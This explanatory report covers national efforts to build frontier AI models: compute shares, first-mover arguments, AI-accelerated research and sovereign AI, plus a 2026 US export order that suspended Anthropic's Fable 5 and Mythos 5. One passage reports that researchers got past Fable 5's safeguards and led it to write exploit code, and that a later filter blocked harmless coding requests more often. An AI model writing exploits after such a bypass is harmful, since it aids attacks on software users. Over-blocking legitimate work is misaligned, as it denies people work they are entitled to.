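# National efforts to match frontier AI: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and other states

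## What it takes to build a frontier model, and where the means are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. Most people know these models through chatbots, but they also write software, search the web and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all from American companies. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. Governments and companies in other places, including China, South Korea, India, Russia and the Gulf, are funding their own models. Their progress depends on a production process with several stages and on a few inputs, some of which come from very few places.

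### From text to a working model

A large language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. It takes in text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and computes which token is likely to come next. It produces a sentence, a proof or a computer program by adding one predicted token after another.

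Developers start with random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, they run trillions of tokens of text through the model. At each step the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over time the weights come to encode grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

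Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers first show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times. A person, a second model or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where software can verify answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come more from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use than from larger models.

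That extra computation happens in the last stage, inference, when the finished model runs for its users. Each token of an answer requires computation, and models that reason at length before answering produce many more tokens. A country that has trained a good model therefore still needs chips to run it, in proportion to how much people use it.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such project, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, in unusual detail. DeepSeek pretrained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. It then trained copies of the base model to specialize in fields such as mathematics, coding and work with software tools, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. Finally, it merged these specialists through distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of teacher models. DeepSeek estimates that the resulting model trails the best closed models in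 reasoning by about three to six months.

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token. In this mixture-of-experts design, much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Total parameters determine how much memory the model takes up, while active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token requires. The difference matters whenever a country announces a model by its size. South Korea's A.X K2, for example, has 256 experts, up from 192 in the previous version, which brought the total to 688 billion parameters but left the active count at 33 billion (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

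Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, is the usual measure of how big an effort was. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make each prediction, and about four more to work out the corrections. For V4-Pro, the rule gives 6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion training tokens, or roughly 10²⁵ operations. If all 1.6 trillion parameters had been active, the figure would be about 33 times higher.

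Colossus, a cluster owned by the American company xAI, was the world's largest in March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives its rated speed as 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, pretraining V4-Pro would take under 14 hours. Real runs reach only a fraction of the rated speed, so a few days is more realistic. A developer also needs the same chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference, so the final run is a poor guide to its total needs.

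When the model is finished, its developer decides whether to publish the weights. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, subject to the licence. Otherwise the weights are closed, and outsiders can only send requests to the developer's servers. Most open-weight releases still leave out the training data and part of the method, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of the exceptions, a small model trained on chips from the American company AMD.

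### What a state has to secure

The inputs are chips, electricity, data, researchers, money and know-how, and they differ a great deal in how easily they change hands.

Chips are the hardest input to obtain. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a supply chain in which a few companies dominate almost every step. Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for about two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Their high-speed memory comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025. The most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon come from one Dutch company, ASML. Even buyers with enough money have to wait for chips, and they may also need government permission.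 The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the rules several times, and it and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Smugglers evade some of these restrictions.

Even the United States does not control the whole chip supply chain, because most of the manufacturing is in Taiwan. South Korea and the Netherlands each control an indispensable part of it, but that has not given either country a frontier developer.

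The amount of electricity needed to build a frontier model is hard to buy at short notice. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts. Colossus, with 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts in all, as much as 250,000 households use. Pilz and colleagues projected that if growth continued at the same rate, the leading cluster of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expected power, rather than chips or money, to become the main constraint.

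Raw data is the cheapest input. Much of it is text from the public web, and some of the cleaned collections are free. Instella-MoE, for example, was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens from open sources. Selecting the data is the hard part. Teams remove duplicates and junk, choose the mixture of subjects, and pay people to write or label examples for post-training, although text generated by other models is replacing some of that labour. Countries whose languages have little text on the web also have less to collect.

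Researchers can move, and companies offer them pay packages worth millions of dollars. Evidence on where they work is thin. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, cites a tally from *The Economist* based on NeurIPS, a leading research conference, in which the United States and China are well ahead. Conference papers are a rough proxy at best, because the people who know how to manage very large training runs may publish little.

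Money can buy most of the above, but the cost of staying at the frontier has risen fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which many governments could afford. Keeping up costs far more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's costs for computing power and infrastructure were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. American developers can cover part of such costs from sales, but the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

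Know-how spreads between developers more easily than the other inputs. DeepSeek built V4 on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and used Muon, a training algorithm that outside researchers had described in 2024. The Korean team behind A.X K2 chose the model's number of attention heads, the components that relate each token to earlier ones, partly based on results that the Chinese developer of the Kimi models had published. In each case, the later team skipped experiments that an earlier team had already run.

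Such knowledge can also substitute for chips. On DeepSeek's own tests, the base model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) performs about as well as the V4-Pro base model from a few months earlier, although its listed active parameters are 8 and 16 billion, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro. By the rule of thumb above, each token takes between a sixth and a third as much arithmetic. DeepSeek attributes part of the gain to better selection of training data.

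Published weights let a government run and adapt a model and see its architecture, but they do not contain the data or the record of failed attempts that would help someone build the next one. The closed American developers disclose much less. Others learn from them mainly by hiring their former staff and by training on their models' outputs (distillation).

### How concentrated the computing power is

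The figure policy papers quote most often is that the United States and China have 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses it, for instance, in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects last updated in August 2026. But the figure dates from the spring of 2025 and comes from the data of Pilz and colleagues, who attributed about 75 percent to the United States and 15 percent to China. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, noted at the time that Germany, Japan and France, traditional powers in scientific computing, had become marginal.

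The researchers searched company announcements, existing lists and other public sources for large AI clusters, and added up the rated performance of their chips by country. They counted a cluster only if, when it began operating, it had at least 1 percent of the leading cluster's performance. They found about 500 systems, which they estimated made up only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, but they still thought the national shares were broadly representative. That is plausible for the United States, where companies advertise their clusters, but less so for China, where owners have reasons not to disclose theirs. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using the same data, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

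A newer estimate does not depend on announcements. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and figures for China's own production to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, for a combined share of about 82 percent. That is the better figure to use now, but the drop from 90 percent does not show that computing power has spread, because the two methods count different things.

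Chips located in one country may belong to a company from another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Elsewhere |
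|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, spring 2025 | Large clusters, by location | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips, by owner | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | no separate figure |

The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling alone could account for much of the gap between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power through 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), which would be about 3 percent of the world total.

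By any of these counts, South Korea, Japan, India, Russia, the whole of Europe and the Gulf together have somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and American cloud companies own some of that. Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A government that buys the same amount of computing power every quarter therefore sees its share of new capacity halve in that time.

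The leading models mostly come from the countries with the most AI chips. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, and for virtually all the top-ranked models, according to CNAS. The best closed models are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail them by some months. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted nine Chinese models among the top ten open models for quality in 2026. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight release as of July, is also Chinese and has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

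Rankings among open models vary with the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026) ranks its developers' own largest model first or second on most measures of coding and tool use, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is far ahead of all other open models on advanced scientific problems.

### The claim

People often describe these national efforts as attempts to replicate the results of American laboratories in order to gain a first-mover position, with some countries succeeding far better than others. This description makes separate claims about what countries are doing, why they are doing it and how well they are succeeding, and each claim can be true or false regardless of the others.

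National efforts to match frontier AI aim at replication, which means reaching a capability that another developer has already shown. This fits poorly with the motive of first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit of being first that a later arrival of equal quality does not get. A developer that replicates a capability is not first with it, so either the aim is to be first in something narrower, such as a home market or a language, or the motive is a different one. Replication ranges widely, from pretraining a model on trillions of tokens to adjusting one that somebody else has published.

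The distribution of chips only partly explines which countries have come close to the frontier. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing power, yet by DeepSeek's own estimate it has come within months of the frontier. No other country outside the United States has a developer at that level, though several can freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

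## The argument that being first brings a lasting advantage

If a second country reached the same AI capability a year after the first, the first-mover advantage would be whatever the first country still had that the second could not obtain.

An advantage supports this argument only if it lasts and comes from being first. Having the best model today does not qualify, because a rival's next release may be better. Scale does not qualify either, because the United States' large stock of AI chips would be just as useful to it if a French laboratory had trained the first large language model. Nor does early adoption, because a country whose firms and hospitals take up AI quickly gains from it no matter who built the model.

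The case for a national race to the frontier then runs as follows:

1. The first country to reach a given level of AI gains something durable.
2. A country that reaches the same level some months later does not gain it.
3. A government can change its country's place in the order by spending money.
4. So it should spend now.

Few people dispute that powerful AI is worth having, but they disagree about whether a country that gets it a few months late permanently loses much of the benefit. The case for a national effort also requires a reason for the state to pay, since companies already have strong commercial motives to build these models. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, and Allan Dafoe offered one in 2021, arguing that governments should treat a technology as strategic when it affects rivalry between states in important ways that companies would not consider on their own.

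### What the first country might keep

The British investor Ian Hogarth made an early version of this argument in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He wrote that, in the extreme, the country that invests most effectively in AI could end up strongest economically, and the one that invests "the earliest and most aggressively" could end up with military supremacy. He thought a third effect might matter even more. General-purpose AI would speed up science, so the leading country might, for example, be the first to build a working fusion reactor.

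In the version of the argument now discussed most, AI speeds up AI research itself. A developer with the best model uses it to write code and run experiments, which brings the next model sooner, and that model is even more useful for research. A follower that reaches the first model's level a year later can start the same process, but by then the leader is several rounds ahead. If each round is quicker than the last, the gap widens until the leader reaches a limit, such as a shortage of chips.

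The first state to have a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software could launch a surprise attack, breaking into a rival's networks before anyone fixes the flaws. The advantage ends once the rival gets a similar model and patches its systems, unless the leader has already done lasting damage. Ding and Dafoe doubt that general-purpose technologies usually change warfare this suddenly. In a 2023 paper based mainly on the case of electricity, they argue that the military effects are broad and delayed, come partly through the wider economy, and favour armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base. If they are right, a lead of a few months in the underlying technology would matter little. The comparison with electricity is weakest for cyberattacks, because an AI model could itself find the flaws to attack.

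The leader can also decide who may use its models and on what terms, which gives it bargaining power. The fear of being cut off gives other states a separate reason to build their own models. But the leader's power lasts only while buyers have no good substitute, so it depends on followers staying behind.

Lastly, early customers may find it hard to switch suppliers. They train their staff on one company's system, connect it to their databases and write software to suit its quirks. Other suppliers then adopt the same technical standards to sell to them. A later competitor would have to offer a cheaper or better model to win these customers over. Of these benefits, this one fits the definition of a lasting advantage most closely, because it remains after a competitor matches the leader's model.

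### Evidence that a lead can grow

The most direct evidence on the research loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

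The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

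METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

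So AI is speeding up AI research in at least one leading company. Whether that produces a first-mover advantage depends on how much the followers speed up, which METR did not study. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the leader and the follower used to make progress at the same pace, and that the follower is L years behind. From now on the leader works at *a* times the old pace and the follower at *b* times. After T years, the distance between them, measured in years of work at the old pace, is L + (a − b) × T. The follower covers that distance at pace *b*, so the time it needs to reach the leader's new level is:

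lag = (L + (a − b) × T) / b

For a follower that starts six months behind, roughly the upper end of DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag, the results are:

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 18 months | 30 months |
| 1.4 | 1 | 11 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 months | 3 months |

If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows quickly. If both double their speed, the follower's lag in time halves, because the follower covers the same distance in half the time.

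The first row probably underestimates followers. For their research, they can buy access to many of the leaders' released models or download open-weight models that are some months older. They also learn from what the leaders publish, which the formula leaves out. But the models that the leaders keep to themselves may be the most useful for research.

Anthropic clearly thinks its rivals could learn a great deal from its work. It redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". If Anthropic is right, part of its lead consists of knowledge that would help others as soon as it leaked. That part of the lead could last as long as the company keeps its secrets, which is difficult because staff in the industry often change employers.

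The loop also still needs people. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research and write papers on it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and plan to repeat the test with newer models. If a model passed, the case for being first would be considerably stronger, because the leader could then use more chips to run more AI researchers.

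### Evidence that a lead wears off

A company that reaches a capability first can charge for it only until someone else sells the same thing for less. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

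Prices fall fastest right after a capability appears, by 66 percent a quarter, compared with 32 percent a quarter two years later. At the faster rate, work that costs $100 when it first becomes possible costs about $12 six months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of capability can briefly charge a premium, which competition and better technology then drive down. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice.

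However, the price data do not show that followers are catching up. OpenAI made both models in the science example, so the leader was undercutting its own product. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the frontier companies less than it seems, because those companies also keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. A customer who wants last year's capability may well buy it from the current leader. The figures also cover only models that people can buy, and a government that kept a powerful model for its own spies and soldiers would not have to worry about the market price.

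Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* provides better evidence about followers. On several measures, the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch AI concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, and would have to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' other software. By these figures, an early lead in a particular capability is valuable only for months.

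Business researchers have studied the same problem in older industries. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) became the standard account. They traced the advantage to a lead in technology, early control of scarce assets, and the costs buyers face in switching suppliers. They also listed advantages for latecomers, who can copy instead of inventing, can wait until the pioneer has found out what customers want, and have no old investments to protect when the technology changes.

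In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis then used historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories to check how pioneers had fared. Earlier studies had relied on surveys of surviving companies, which leave out pioneers that failed and let successful latecomers describe themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis found that 47 percent of pioneers failed, and that the companies that led while the market was first growing had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

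Most of those categories were consumer goods, such as diapers and video recorders, which do not help design their successors as AI might. But AI companies have followed a similar pattern so far. OpenAI built ChatGPT on Google's transformer design. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic only in 2021, and OpenAI's head start did not prevent it from competing. However, all three companies are American, and staff and investors move among them more easily than between rival states.

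### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Ding's more basic objection, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), is that even a real lead in invention does little to decide which country ends up strongest. He argues that the outcome depends instead on how widely each country uses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, across its whole economy. The usual view, which he calls the "leading sector" theory, is that a country rises by monopolizing innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. He compares the two theories in three historical cases: Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century.

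Japan once gained the kind of lead that governments now want in AI. It was ahead in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many American commentators expected it to take over economic leadership. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding explains that Japanese productivity grew about as fast as American productivity in the industries that produced information technology, but fell far behind in the much larger set of industries that used it intensively. He attributes such differences largely to education and training that spread engineering skills beyond the best laboratories. He also points to the Soviet Union, which pioneered some technologies but lacked the market institutions to spread them.

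He thinks the United States focuses too much on keeping advanced technology away from China, and that China will adopt AI less effectively the more its ruling party directs the process. A government that accepted his argument would put money into training engineers and helping small companies use AI, and would worry less about who trained the best model.

Ding's theory rests on only three cases, and it assumes that a country can get hold of a technology to spread it. Foreigners could buy electric motors and learn to build them, but a frontier model on a company's own servers is easier to withhold. Also, no earlier general-purpose technology did much of the work of inventing its own next version. If AI comes to do that, a country that leads in invention could stay ahead even of one that is better at using AI.

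Kapoor and colleagues agree with Ding about the importance of use, but they don't rely on his historical cases. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI affects society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so a country's six-month lead in models could end before its trials do. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a first mover would have little to withhold from others.

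### What a government can buy

Even if a lead lasts, a government must first be able to gain one. Anthropic's spending on computing power, now close to $40 billion a year, is growing about fourfold annually, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Public AI programmes have been much smaller. The $2.2 billion plan that South Korea announced in 2018, one of the larger ones of its time, would cover about three weeks of Anthropic's current spending. China's progress with far fewer chips shows that spending is not the only factor, but its developers have been following others, which costs less than leading.

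The hope of a first-mover advantage gives a country that is well behind little reason to pay for a frontier model now. If being first brings a lasting benefit, another country will probably get it, and money spent on that goal will be wasted. If it doesn't, the country can wait and get the same capability later at a fraction of the price. The argument makes sense for the United States, and for China if it is close enough to overtake. For other countries, it could at most justify a narrower aim, such as being first with AI for an industry they already lead.

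### Who has said that they want to be first

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The remark is the best-known statement of the idea that the winner takes everything. He also said he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its know-how if it became the leader. He did not explain how a leader would rule the world, or how long a lead would have to last.

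Two months earlier, China's cabinet, the State Council, had issued a much more detailed statement, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its opening lines give one purpose of the plan as "to build China's first-mover advantage", as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council wanted China to keep pace with advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

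This is the clearest official use of the term, but the State Council wrote the plan before large language models became important, so it was not about frontier models in today's sense. It covered everything from factory robots to elderly care, and set 2030 targets of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry and 10 trillion for related industries. Most of the expected gain therefore lay in using AI across the economy, as Ding would recommend, even though the stated ambition was to move first.

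American officials have talked more about winning. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, wrote in its final report in 2021 that "we must win the AI competition" with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, treats that report as a prime example of AI nationalism and objects to portraying AI as a zero-sum contest whose victor dominates all other nations. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI strategy *Winning the Race* and argued in it that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". That claim is about size, and the country with the largest ecosystem need not have been first.

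Hogarth, whose essay gave AI nationalism its name, predicted in 2018 that governments would subsidize their own AI companies and block foreign takeovers of them. He called nationalism a dangerous path and hoped that countries would instead come to treat AI as a global public good. His chronology of the race includes South Korea's 2018 plan to rank among the global top four by 2022. Fourth place brings no first-mover advantage, so South Korea must have had other reasons for funding the plan.

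## The other motive: not depending on a foreign supplier

One reason to build a national model is fear of losing access to foreign ones. The South Korean consortium that trained A.X K1, the predecessor of A.X K2, wrote that it wanted to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models", as quoted in CNAS's index of government projects. A country with that aim can accept a model well behind the frontier, as long as the model is good enough for its purposes and no foreign company or government can suddenly change the terms of use.

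### What makes AI sovereign

This aim is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a state can run, change and govern without a foreign supplier's permission. Governments use the term more loosely. The CNAS index counts any government-backed project that is explicitly linked to national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into domestic computing power, models or data. A project can meet that definition and still stop working if an American company withdraws. The index includes Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign AI cloud, for example, which the American company Oracle operates on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

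Abu Dhabi has secured data residency, which keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate but doesn't determine who can switch off the service. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, thinks Canadians worried about foreigners controlling their infrastructure and using their data, but lost sight of the risk of losing access to the most capable models.

A state that owns its data centre controls more, but it still needs a model to run there, and the leading American developers do not let customers download theirs. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, the German security researcher Thorsten Holz says digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, and does not require self-sufficiency. Self-sufficiency would mean making everything at home, including the machines that print the chips, which not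 even the United States does.

One way to test an arrangement for foreign dependence is to ask what would still run, and what its users could still improve, if every foreign supplier refused service starting tomorrow.

| Arrangement | What still runs | What users can still improve |
|---|---|---|
| Rented model on a foreign supplier's servers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Downloaded open-weight model on imported chips at home | The model | Its behaviour, through further training |
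| Model trained at home on imported chips | The model | The model and its successors, as far as the existing chips allow |

Renting a model offers no protection, because every request goes to the supplier's machines. A downloaded model is much safer, because its developer cannot recall the weights and local engineers can keep adapting them. But the weights alone are little help in building the next version, and the developer may stop publishing new ones. The Decoder reports that Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on commercial companies to keep releasing open-weight models.

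A team that has trained its own model can train another, but only on the chips it has, since it cannot add more or replace broken ones. With worldwide chip sales growing so fast, a country with a fixed stock would soon fall behind, though its existing services would keep running for years. Sovereignty is therefore a matter of degree. The European Commission's draft Cloud and AI Development Act would treat it that way, grading cloud and AI infrastructure on a four-level scale, according to DigiconAsia (2026).

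### From a restricted release to a worldwide shutdown

Until 2026, governments could assume that a foreign AI supplier was unlikely to refuse them service. On 7 April, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme that gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The company withheld the model from everyone else so that these partners could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. On 2 June, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the programme and predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

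At this stage, a private company decided which foreigners could use the model, and governments had to ask it for access. In April, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). In late May, European Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to request access (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Canada's AI minister, by contrast, called the restriction "responsible" (Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026)). In early June, the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions gained access, as did a few South Korean organizations, including Samsung Electronics and the state internet security agency.

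On 9 June, Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

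The order did not apply to Americans, but they lost access too, because Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the rule took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States and cut off Americans abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that requests also reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or automated agents. It describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

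A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, several other models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability that a Chinese developer already offered them. Reports based on anonymous sources also said that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access.

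Access returned in stages, first for Americans. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised American officials earlier access to new models for testing.

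Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly more restricted product, on terms that an American company and the American government had agreed.

Mythos 5 took longer to reach them. Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that in mid-July the large British banks still had no date for access, although the British operations of some American banks already had access. Anthropic said it had begun to supply organizations abroad and was coordinating the expansion with the US government. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) instead describes Washington as keeping its export restrictions on Mythos 5 for India. Under either description,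 American officials still had a say in who received the model. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme through which security professionals can apply for access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1.

The public shutdown did limited practical damage because it lasted 19 days and customers could still use Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 4.8, and those of its competitors. But it showed that the US government could withdraw a commercial model from foreign users within hours, and would do so to allies. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

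### How other countries reacted

A European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the order illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, was blunter. He compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *Shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble for sovereign AI*).

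European researchers agreed on the warning but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the model of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build anything to compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy. A contract alone would not have prevented the June shutdown, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers, but the trade threats might have deterred the American government.

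Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the suspension to the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks had become dangerously dependent on one another. He blamed nobody, but said "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", and recommended diversifying (The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). Diversifying works only if the alternative suppliers answer to different governments. According to *Sovereign AI* (2026), a report by the Canadian bank RBC, three American companies receive around 85 percent of Canada's spending on cloud infrastructure, and another three supply about 88 percent of the AI models that its businesses use. Spreading work among the three model suppliers would protect a Canadian company if one of them failed, but not if an American order covered all three.

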